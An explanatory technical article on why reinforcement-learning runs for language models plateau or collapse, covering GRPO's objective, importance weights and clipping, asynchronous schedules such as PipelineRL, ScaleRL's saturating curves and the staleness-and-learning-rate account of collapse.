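# Why reinforcement learning runs for language models stall or collapse, and what asynchronous training has to do with it

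## How language models are trained by reinforcement, and where asynchrony enters

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. The model generates answers to a set of prompts, a checking program or a second model scores each answer, and an optimizer changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A training run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and for long tasks in which the model uses tools.

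Many published runs stop improving after some number of cycles. The score either levels off or drops abruptly, and when it drops, the model's text may turn to nonsense. Developers have moved towards asynchronous training, which generates answers and changes weights at the same time on separate processors. This makes better use of expensive hardware, but the model learns from answers that older versions of it generated. Researchers disagree about how much of the stalling and collapse comes from those old answers.

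### One training cycle

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the generating program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities. A *rollout* is one complete answer or task attempt generated during training. An *update*, or step, is one change the optimizer makes to the weights, and researchers usually measure the length of a run in updates.

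Each cycle begins with a batch of prompts. The standard set-up in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses 48 mathematics problems per update. The model generates 16 answers to each problem, which makes 768 answers, or rollouts, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. A checker then compares the final result of each rollout with the known solution and assigns a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

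The raw reward is a poor guide, because a correct answer to an easy problem shows little. The optimizer works instead with the *advantage*, a measure of how much better a rollout did than one could have expected. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. Zhihong Shao and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the expectation. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

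$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from their mean.

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If two of the four were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. A correct answer therefore has a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. In a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, a single correct answer has an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the 63 wrong answers about −0.13. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all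 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the advantage of the whole answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the optimizer's step to the product of this advantage and the gradient of the logarithm of the token's probability. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely, so a positive advantage moves the weights along it and a negative advantage moves them against it. The optimizer sums these products over the whole batch and multiplies the sum by a small factor, the learning rate, to get the update. In the group of four, one update makes the tokens of the correct answer somewhat more probable and those of the three wrong answers somewhat less probable.

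### Old data and the importance weight

So far, the policy being trained has also generated the rollouts, which makes them *on-policy* data. After the optimizer updates the model, any leftover rollouts come from an earlier policy and are *off-policy* data. The *learner policy* $\pi$ is the current model, with probabilities as the training program computes them. The *behaviour policy* $\mu$ is the model that generated the rollout, with probabilities as the generating program recorded them. *Policy lag* is the number of updates between the weights that generated a rollout and the weights being trained, and data with a large lag is *stale*.

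The standard correction for off-policy data is the *importance weight*, the ratio $\pi/\mu$. If the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the learner policy now gives it 0.3, the token appears less often in the old data than it would in fresh data, so it should count 1.5 times. A token that has become half as likely should count half. The exact weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, which can grow very large even when each ratio is close to 1. For example, a thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. GRPO instead weights each token by its own ratio, which is an approximation.

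In full, GRPO gives the $t$-th token of answer $i$ the term

$$L_{i,t} = \min\Big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

and maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{mean}_i\,(\text{mean}_t\,L_{i,t})\,\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is the importance weight of the token. The inner mean runs over the tokens of one answer, the outer mean runs over the $G$ answers in the group, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over groups of answers from $\mu$. The clip function raises weights below $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ and lowers weights above $1+\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The last term penalizes, with strength $\beta$, the distance $D_{\text{KL}}$ between the learner policy and a reference copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues leave the penalty out, as do several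 other large training efforts.

The clipping comes from an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) wanted to make several updates from one batch of data, but found that without a restraint the policy changed so much that its performance suffered. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average was −0.39 without a restraint and 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

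Its effect depends on the sign of the advantage, because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the tokens in the group of four behave as follows.

| Importance weight of the token | Correct answer (advantage +1.73) | Wrong answer (advantage −0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Term is 0.87; the update raises the token's probability | Term is fixed at −0.46; no effect |
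| 1.0 | Term is 1.73; the update raises the probability | Term is −0.58; the update lowers the probability |
| 1.5 | Term is fixed at 2.08; no effect | Term is −0.87; the update lowers the probability |
| 3.0 | Term is fixed at 2.08; no effect | Term is −1.73; the update lowers the probability, three times as strongly as at 1.0 |

Clipping therefore stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct answer once the token is 20 per cent more likely than it was under the behaviour policy, and stops pushing it down in a wrong answer once the token is 20 per cent less likely. It does not apply to changes in the undesired direction, so the optimizer can still reverse them. As the bottom right cell of the table shows, a token from a wrong answer that has since become much more likely therefore carries a large weight, and the formula sets no upper limit on it.

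If each batch is used for only one update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, all the importance weights should equal 1 and clipping should have no effect. In practice, $\pi$ and $\mu$ are computed by different programs, one built for fast generation and the other for computing gradients. Khatri and colleagues point out that the two programs give slightly different probabilities for identical model parameters. This *training-inference mismatch* makes even fresh data slightly off-policy.

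### Why synchronous training leaves processors idle

Fully on-policy training is synchronous. The system generates a batch, waits for the last rollout to finish, makes one update, and copies the new weights back to the generating program before starting the next batch. Processors sit idle during the wait because rollouts differ enormously in length. The slides that accompany *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, give the example of a batch of ten-minute rollouts with a single two-hour one. The batch takes two hours, and a processor that had only short rollouts to generate is idle for 110 of the 120 minutes. *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, Hugging Face's survey of 16 open-source training libraries, reports that a handful of slow rollouts can hold up hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) at the largest scale.

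Adding GPUs does little to help. A GPU generates text efficiently only when it works on many rollouts at once, because it must read the model's weights from memory to generate each next token, whether for one rollout or a hundred. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, tokens per second rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to about 128. Doubling the number of GPUs halves each one's share of a batch, but therefore hardly shortens the time the batch takes. Each GPU also becomes less efficient as the batch proceeds, because the short rollouts finish first and leave it working on one or two long ones at a small fraction of its capacity.

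### Two schedules that trade freshness for speed

One remedy is to generate a much larger batch and make several updates from it. With eight updates per batch and the batch size of Khatri and colleagues, the steps are these:

1. Copy the current weights to the generating program.
2. Generate 16 answers to each of 384 prompts, 6,144 rollouts in all, and wait for the last one.
3. Divide the rollouts into eight portions of 768.
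4. Make one update from each portion in turn, then go back to the start.

The first update uses fresh data. Each update changes the weights, so the second uses data that is one update old, and the eighth uses data that is seven updates old. The lag averages 3.5 updates and returns to zero after the eighth, when the cycle repeats. Each processor has more rollouts to work on, and the long wait comes once every eight updates instead of at every update. But when Piché and colleagues raised the number of updates per batch from 32 to 64, training diverged.

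Piché and colleagues call this schedule conventional reinforcement learning, since generation and training still take turns, but Khatri and colleagues call it PPO-off-policy-8 and count it among the asynchronous methods. In a concurrent variant, which Piché and colleagues attribute to Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), the next large batch is generated while the trainer is still working through the last one. Neither process waits for the other, but with eight updates per batch, the data is between eight and fifteen updates old when the trainer uses it.

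PipelineRL, the system of Piché and colleagues, does away with the large batch. Generation and training run continuously on separate GPUs, with a queue between them. The generating program repeats a short loop:

1. Send any finished rollouts to the queue.
2. Start new prompts in the places that have come free, so that the number of rollouts in progress stays constant.
3. If the trainer has new weights ready, pause briefly and load them.
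4. Generate the next token of every rollout in progress, and start again.

The trainer takes a batch from the queue as soon as enough rollouts have finished, makes one update, and makes the new weights available to the generating program. Training doesn't wait for long rollouts to finish. They continue from where they were under the new weights, so several versions of the model may contribute to a single answer.

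The lag then differs from token to token, and the earliest tokens lag the most. Suppose versions 10, 11, 12 and 13 of the model each generated a quarter of an answer, and the trainer picks it up at version 15. The quarters are then five, four, three and two updates old, an average of 3.5. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits this average into two parts. In this example, 1.5 updates of lag built up during generation and 2 more while the finished answer waited in the queue. Making eight updates on one large batch also gives an average lag of 3.5, but each of those updates uses staler data than the one before, whereas every batch in PipelineRL contains about the same mixture of older and newer tokens.

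Ignoring the queue, the maximum lag is roughly the duration of the longest rollout divided by the time between updates. If the longest rollout takes ten minutes and the trainer makes an update every two minutes, the rollout's first tokens are about five updates old when it finishes. Faster training hardware therefore makes the data staler. Developers can cap the lag. Khatri and colleagues make the trainer wait whenever it gets eight updates ahead of the generators. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a stricter cap in its language model's reinforcement-learning runs, which discarded rollouts more than one update old.

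To avoid rereading the whole text for every new token, the generating program stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. If the weights are replaced mid-answer, these results still come from the old model, and recomputing them takes time. Piché and colleagues used a simulation to compare keeping the old cache with recomputing it, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens and new weights about every 64 tokens. With the old cache, the token probabilities were only slightly further from the newest model's than with a recomputed one, and in both cases they were closer than those of rollouts generated entirely by old weights. The test used checkpoints from a run of just 222 updates, so it is weak evidence about the later part of a long run. The Motif 3 developers also kept the old cache.

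A count of updates is only a rough measure of how far two policies differ. In the main experiment of Piché and colleagues, some tokens lagged by more than 50,000 rollouts, or about 49 updates, though only the opening tokens of the slowest rollouts lagged that far. They also tracked *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that a set of unequally weighted ones is worth. By that measure, PipelineRL's data was about as close to on-policy as data from the large-batch schedule with eight updates, where the lag never exceeds seven updates.

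Staleness and asynchrony are separate matters. The large-batch schedule trains on stale data even though generation and training never overlap. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system in which they do overlap, yet all the data stays on-policy. The trainer computes gradients for finished rollouts while others are still in progress, and the weights stay fixed until the whole batch has been processed. This system still has to wait for the slowest rollout before each update, and removing that wait makes the data stale.

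### What it means for a run to stop scaling

Reports that a training method "stops scaling" can refer to quite different events. In a *plateau* the reward levels off while training stays healthy. Khatri and colleagues describe the approach to a plateau with an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C$ is the computing time spent, $R(C)$ is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, $R_0$ is its starting level, and $A$ is the ceiling (unrelated to the advantage $\hat{A}_i$). At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B$ equal to 2, a run that has used ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ has made 99 per cent of the gain it will ever make. More computing time is then nearly useless, although nothing has broken.

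*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *collapse* as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward on training rollouts, and uses accuracy on separate test problems as supporting evidence. Exploding gradients or degenerate text often accompany the drop. The reward may rise normally until shortly before a collapse, so a rising reward does not prove that a run is safe.

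Finally, a run may end simply because the experimenters stopped it. Piché and colleagues stopped theirs at 1,000 updates, so we don't know what would have happened at 2,000. A run described as "stable" might likewise have collapsed had it continued. Song and colleagues call a run stable if it did not collapse within the period they had chosen, and they found that a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. Khatri and colleagues limited their first round of comparisons to 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some variants became unstable beyond that point, so a limited budget can also hide instability.

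### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for plateaus and collapses, and more than one may apply to a single run. The first is that rollouts from earlier weights bias each update away from the direction that fresh rollouts would give. Song and colleagues argue that this bias can grow with both the lag and the learning rate. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the second, that stale rollouts produce a few very large importance weights, so a small number of rollouts dominates the update. The third is that numerical differences between the generating program and the training program distort the importance weights, even when both programs hold the same model. The fourth is that the limit comes from the objective and the training data, so fresher rollouts alone would not raise it. For example, the objective's formula may suppress useful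 updates, or the training set may contain only prompts that the model always solves or never solves.

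## How far training runs get before they level off or collapse

The most detailed public record of where training runs stop improving comes from Khatri and colleagues. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes and combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on mathematics problems. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model that has 16 alternative sub-networks (experts) and uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

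To measure progress, Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 updates, the model generated 16 answers to each held-back problem, and the share of correct answers, or pass rate, gave one point on the curve of reward against computing time. Because the held-back problems resemble the training problems, the curve measures how well the model has learned that kind of problem, not how well it does on others. A standard run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to train. One pass through the training problems took about 1,000 updates and 1,500 GPU-hours.

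### Where the recipes broke down

The comparisons of single design choices started from a baseline close to GRPO, with PipelineRL's continuous generation and a maximum lag of eight updates. Its clipping followed DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets the upper limit on importance weights further from 1 than the lower limit. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, by which time more than 10 per cent of its rollouts were being cut off at the length limit. Several single changes let it run longer, including CISPO, an objective that caps large importance weights but keeps every token in the update.

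| Recipe | GPU-hours before instability | Share of its total gain that a standard ScaleRL run has made by then |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 3,500 | 65% |
| Baseline with the upper clipping limit at 1.26 | about 5,000 | 79% |
| Baseline with a 32-bit output layer | about 6,000 | 84% |
| Baseline with the CISPO objective | about 7,000 | 87% |
| GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's | about 6,000 | 84% |

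The percentages come from the ScaleRL curve worked out below. At the point where these recipes failed, a ScaleRL run would still have had 13 to 35 per cent of its gain ahead of it. Instability therefore ended these runs well before the plateau that ScaleRL later reached. At the early rate of 1.5 GPU-hours per update, the runs lasted between 2,300 and 4,700 updates, or fewer if their answers grew longer during training. Khatri and colleagues report repeated runs only for ScaleRL, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

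Other runs failed at no typical point. Several runs with GSPO, an objective that assigns one importance weight to each whole answer, diverged mid-training. Restarting from a saved copy of the model stabilized the 8-billion-parameter model. With the Scout model, the instability came back after every restart, and Khatri and colleagues found no programming error that could explain it.

ScaleRL lasted much longer. Runs with the standard batch of 768 rollouts stayed stable for 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates, and the Scout run about 50,000 GPU-hours and 7,100 updates. None of these collapsed before the experimenters ended them. The largest run used 2,048 rollouts per update. (The main text of the paper once calls these 2,048 prompts, but it also describes the larger batch as about 2.5 times the standard one, which fits rollouts.)

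### Why a healthy run also seems to stop

For the standard ScaleRL run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling $A$ of 0.61, a steepness $B$ of 1.92 and a midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,542 GPU-hours. The share of the attainable gain that the run has made after 16,000 GPU-hours is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + (2{,}542/16{,}000)^{1.92}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.029} \approx 0.97.$$

After 32,000 GPU-hours the share is 0.99, so doubling the length of the run adds about 2 per cent of the gain. Even for a model that started with a pass rate of zero, that would be only 1.3 percentage points. When Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction, and they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. The model is still improving, but the improvement is smaller than the difference there can be between two identical runs, and on a graph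 the model seems to have stopped improving.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first part of a run and checking how well it predicted the rest. They used the first 8,000 GPU-hours of standard runs to predict the next 8,000, and the first 50,000 of the largest run to predict the next 50,000. The predictions were close, but they were also easier than they sound. According to its fitted curve, the largest run had made 93 per cent of its maximum gain by the halfway point and 98 per cent by the end, which left at most 3 percentage points of improvement to predict.

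The predicted ceiling still depended on the type of curve. Researchers studying pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, usually fit a power law, in which each doubling of computing time shrinks the remaining gap to the ceiling by the same factor. A power law fitted to the first half of the largest run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

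### What raises the ceiling

Batch size, answer length and model size all changed the fitted ceiling.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling $A$ | GPU-hours to half of the gain | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 rollouts per update | 0.605 | 2,818 | 9,800 |
| 768 rollouts per update (standard) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 39,700 |
| Standard batch, answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
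| Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 16,100 |

The larger batch and the longer answers each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but slowed improvement. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 90 per cent of its total gain, the large-batch run 37 per cent and the long-answer run 34 per cent. A developer comparing the three at that point could easily choose the standard run, which has the lowest ceiling. The larger model, Scout, passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the computing time.

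A run can also level off on one test while still improving on another. With smaller batches, scores on separate benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition, stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. Larger batches avoided this early plateau, although entropy fell at almost the same rate per update.

Among changes to the recipe, the numerical precision of the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, had one of the largest effects. When Khatri and colleagues computed this layer with 32-bit numbers in both the generating and the training program, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling substantially. With DAPO's objective, loosening the upper clipping limit raised the ceiling up to a point, then lowered it. CISPO was much less sensitive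 to its clipping limit, and caps of 4, 5 and 8 on the importance weights gave nearly the same result. Khatri and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

These gains mostly vanished when Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL recipe, put one choice at a time back to its older setting, and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings in these leave-one-out tests all lay within the 2-point margin of error. The choices still affected how fast performance climbed. With the ceiling held equal, going back to DAPO's objective lowered the steepness $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

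Khatri and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the remedies. The 32-bit output layer helps most with objectives like those of GRPO and DAPO, which are sensitive to small numerical errors. ScaleRL uses CISPO, with which these errors probably do less damage, so the extra precision has less to prevent. The overlap is only partial, since on Scout the 32-bit layer improved results even within ScaleRL. With that change alone, the baseline also reached 0.61, the ceiling of the full recipe. This suggests that the model, the problems, the batch size and the answer length together set a limit, and that defects in a recipe keep a run below it. If so, once a few remedies have brought a run up to the limit, further ones can only help it get there faster.

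Part of the difference may also come from how the curves were fitted. Most of the early comparisons ended by 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out the first 1,500, so each fit used roughly 15 measurements. At 4,000 GPU-hours, a standard ScaleRL run has made only about 70 per cent of its gain, and the baseline was already becoming unstable. A decline in reward shortly before a breakdown lowers the fitted limit, so some of the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 may reflect a later breakdown rather than a higher true limit.

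The most relevant comparison for asynchronous training is between PipelineRL and the large-batch schedule with eight updates per batch. Khatri and colleagues found similar ceilings for the two, and PipelineRL reached its ceiling sooner because its processors spent less time idle. In an appendix, they partly contradict this by saying that PipelineRL also raises the ceiling because its data stays closer to on-policy. The leave-one-out test supports the main text, because going back to the large-batch schedule left the ceiling within the margin of error. Within PipelineRL, maximum lags of four and eight updates worked equally well. Staler data did not measurably lower the ceiling in this range, but the tests do not show whether larger lags would.

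### Later tests of the curve

Khatri and colleagues drew nearly all their mathematics problems from one collection. *How to scale RL* (2025), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that this left open whether the results would hold for other data and how to choose the starting model.

Other researchers have since fitted the same curve to other models and tasks. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with different numbers of answers per problem. With fewer answers per problem, the models improved quickly at first but leveled off early, while with more answers they kept improving for longer. Increasing the number beyond about 512, up to 2,048, brought no further benefit.

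This result and ScaleRL's both fit the finding that larger batches plateau later and higher. In ScaleRL, anything from 8 to 32 answers per problem gave nearly the same curve, but Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, so more answers per problem meant fewer problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues kept the number of problems at 32, so their batch grew with the number of answers per problem.

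*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* applied the curve to a model that learns to prove theorems from problems it partly generates itself.

In that 2026 paper, the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1 per cent when the researchers dropped a random half of the measurements. They still use the fit only to supplement long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

Two companies instead report *log-linear* gains, meaning that each doubling of the number of training steps adds the same amount to the score. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows this growth on the training problems. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly, and Meta reports no plateau. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear gains over thousands of steps.

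Microsoft's climb took a series of runs, however, and some of them collapsed. After a collapse, the developers trained an earlier version of the model to imitate successful rollouts from the failed run, then resumed reinforcement learning from there. They also switched to newer base models and raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The ceiling in ScaleRL's curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers raise it. A series of runs under changing conditions can therefore keep climbing even if each run would level off.

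Log-linear growth and an S-shaped curve are also hard to tell apart until late in a run. On the standard ScaleRL curve, going from 1,271 to 2,542 GPU-hours adds 29 per cent of the total gain, and doubling again to 5,084 adds another 29 per cent. The next three doublings add 14, 5 and 1 per cent. A developer who stopped at 5,084 GPU-hours would see steady growth with no sign of a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a log-linear slope because its runs were too short to determine the ceiling reliably.

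*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted log-linear and S-shaped curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and programming. The two fits were almost indistinguishable. Both runs then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing time. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, whereas the mixed run levelled off and followed the S-shaped curve better on average. Log-linear growth must eventually end because a score can't exceed 100 per cent, but it may last for as long as a developer can afford to train.

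The same experiment shows that a fitted ceiling may mean little when a run is short. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fitting the same scores gave a ceiling of 0.485 when they were plotted against GPU-hours and 0.380 when they were plotted against steps. For the mathematics-only run on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the fitted ceiling reached 1.0, the highest value the procedure allowed. ScaleRL's ceilings are more trustworthy because they were fitted to longer runs that had visibly flattened. The choice of score also affects how well results can be extrapolated. In two video games, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, could not extrapolate the average score well, but could extrapolate a rating based on pairwise comparisons between trained players.

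### Why step counts from different papers do not compare

The largest ScaleRL run made 7,400 updates, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues stopped at step 350. Most of this 21-fold difference comes from how the two groups count and configure their training.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues use "step" for a whole cycle of generation and training. In each step, the model generates 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and the optimizer then makes four updates, each on the answers to 128 problems. So 350 steps are 1,400 updates, and the ratio falls from 21 to about 5. Each update uses 2,048 rollouts, the same number as in the largest ScaleRL run.

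The learning rates also differed. Khatri and colleagues list $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the $10^{-6}$ that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used. Both studies used optimizers that rescale the gradient, so the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the weights.

 

The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate roughly measures how far a run moves the model's weights. This product is 0.0037 for the ScaleRL run and 0.0014 for the other, so by this measure the ScaleRL run moved its weights only about 2.6 times as far.

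The learning rate matters even more for collapse. Song and colleagues found that the number of updates before a collapse is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles the number of updates. In their experiments with Llama models, collapsing runs failed at about the same cumulative learning rate (the sum of the rates used in each update), even when they copied new weights to the generating program at different intervals. This total was different for Qwen3-8B, so the limit is not the same for every model. A run that lasts 5,000 updates at a low learning rate is not necessarily more stable than one that collapses after 3,000 at a higher rate.

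Batch size changes how much experience goes into an update. Cheng, Xie and colleagues measure the computing time spent on generation by the total number of rollouts,

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per update, $n$ the number of answers per problem and $M$ the number of updates. A thousand updates amount to 768,000 rollouts with ScaleRL's standard batch. With the batch that Microsoft AI used, which could hold up to 12,000 rollouts, they could amount to 12 million.

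Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got the best results by scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, multiplying the batch size by eight multiplies the learning rate by about 2.8, so each update uses more data and moves the weights further.

Lag is also measured in different units. Khatri and colleagues, in ScaleRL, and Microsoft AI both set the maximum lag at eight, but Khatri and colleagues count single updates, while Microsoft counts transfers of new weights to the generating program. Microsoft's trainer makes five updates before each transfer, so its oldest rollouts may be 40 updates old.

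GPU-hours avoid some of these difficulties, but they depend on the type of GPU, the size of the model and the length of the answers. Khatri and colleagues describe their largest run as 3.5 times as long as that of ProRL, an earlier project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 updates. Their run used about six times as many GPU-hours, on a model more than five times as large.

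## The view that old data is the cause

Song and colleagues attribute collapse to how far the weights move between when the model generates a rollout and when the optimizer trains on it. That distance depends on the learning rate as much as on the lag. Eight updates of lag can leave the policy almost unchanged or make it very different, depending on how much each update changes the weights. If they are right, a developer who doubles the lag must halve the learning rate to stay safe, and capping the lag gives no protection by itself.

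### How the bias grows and resets

In their experiments, the trainer sends new weights to the generating program every $S$ updates, where $S$ is the *synchronization interval*. As in the large-batch schedule, the lag increases by one with each update and returns to zero at the next transfer. The average lag is $(S-1)/2$, or 3.5 updates for $S = 8$ and 15.5 for $S = 32$.

Song and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that divides the gradient for each weight by its recent typical size. One update therefore moves a weight by an amount on the order of the learning rate $\eta$, even if its gradient is very large. After $k$ updates in the same direction, the weight has moved by about $k\eta$, so thirty-one updates at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ move it about as far as three at $10^{-6}$.

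As the weights move away from those that generated the rollouts, the *bias*, or average difference from an update on fresh rollouts, can grow. Part of it arises because GRPO's token-by-token importance weights only approximately correct for the old policy's choice of answers. The rest comes from the weighting of each answer, which still depends on the old policy. Song and colleagues prove that if the policy changes smoothly with the weights, the bias $\delta_t$ at update $t$ satisfies

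$$\lVert \delta_t \rVert \le C\,k_t\,\eta,$$

where $k_t$ is the lag at that update and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model and the optimizer. On a graph, this upper limit is a sawtooth that climbs for $S$ updates and drops to zero at each transfer. The actual bias may be much smaller, and the formula does not determine its direction.

### How bias could become steady drift

A bias is dangerous if it keeps pushing the weights in the direction they have just moved, because each push then enlarges the next one. A bias that returns to zero every few updates may do no harm. Song and colleagues show that GRPO's scaling of rewards can create the self-reinforcing kind on hard problems. For example, a model might have solved a problem 10 per cent of the time when it generated the rollouts, but 20 per cent of the time now. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.3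 at the old success rate and 0.4 at the current one, so the stale rollouts produce an update a third stronger than fresh ones would. On easy problems the effect reverses. If the success rate has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, the stale update is a quarter weaker than a fresh one.

These figures hold for very large groups, and the effect disappears in groups of two or three answers. Clipping also counteracts the drift, because it blocks updates that move a token's probability further in the direction it has already gone. Song and colleagues therefore assume, rather than prove, that stale data reinforces its own errors. They also assume that the direction of the drift persists through each transfer of weights, and they work out what follows from both assumptions.

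Let $s$ be the speed of the drift as a share of the fastest speed the optimizer allows. From one synchronization to the next it changes according to

$$s_{n+1} = \Phi(\gamma s_n),$$

where the gain $\gamma$ is proportional to the average lag times the learning rate, divided by the random noise in the gradient. The function $\Phi$ levels off at 1 because AdamW limits the size of each step. A simple example is $\Phi(r) = r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a drift of 0.1 roughly halves at every synchronization and dies out. With $\gamma = 2$, it grows to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.59 over the next three and settles at 0.87. The switch between the two outcomes comes at $\gamma = 1$.

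The model thus predicts a sharp boundary between stable and unstable runs at a fixed value of the average lag times the learning rate, which means a roughly fixed value of $S\eta$. It also predicts when an unstable run will fail. Well above the boundary, the weights drift at close to full speed whatever the lag. Raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 4, for example, only raises $s$ from 0.87 to 0.97. If training fails once the weights have drifted a certain distance from their starting point, it fails when the cumulative learning rate $t\eta$ reaches a fixed value, where $t$ is the number of updates. Song and colleagues call this relationship a collapse clock.

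### The measured boundary

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. They combined three synchronization intervals with four constant learning rates. The two models gave identical results. The table shows the update at which each run collapsed, with $S\eta$ in millionths in brackets.

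| Interval $S$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 (8.0) | 64 (4.0) | stable (1.6) | stable (0.8) |
| 16 | 32 (16.0) | 64 (8.0) | 160 (3.2) | stable (1.6) |
| 32 | 32 (32.0) | 64 (16.0) | 160 (6.4) | 320 (3.2) |

Every run with $S\eta$ of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run with $S\eta$ of $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. The runs that collapsed did so at a cumulative learning rate of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, regardless of the interval. At the highest learning rate, the models failed after just over one pass through the training problems.

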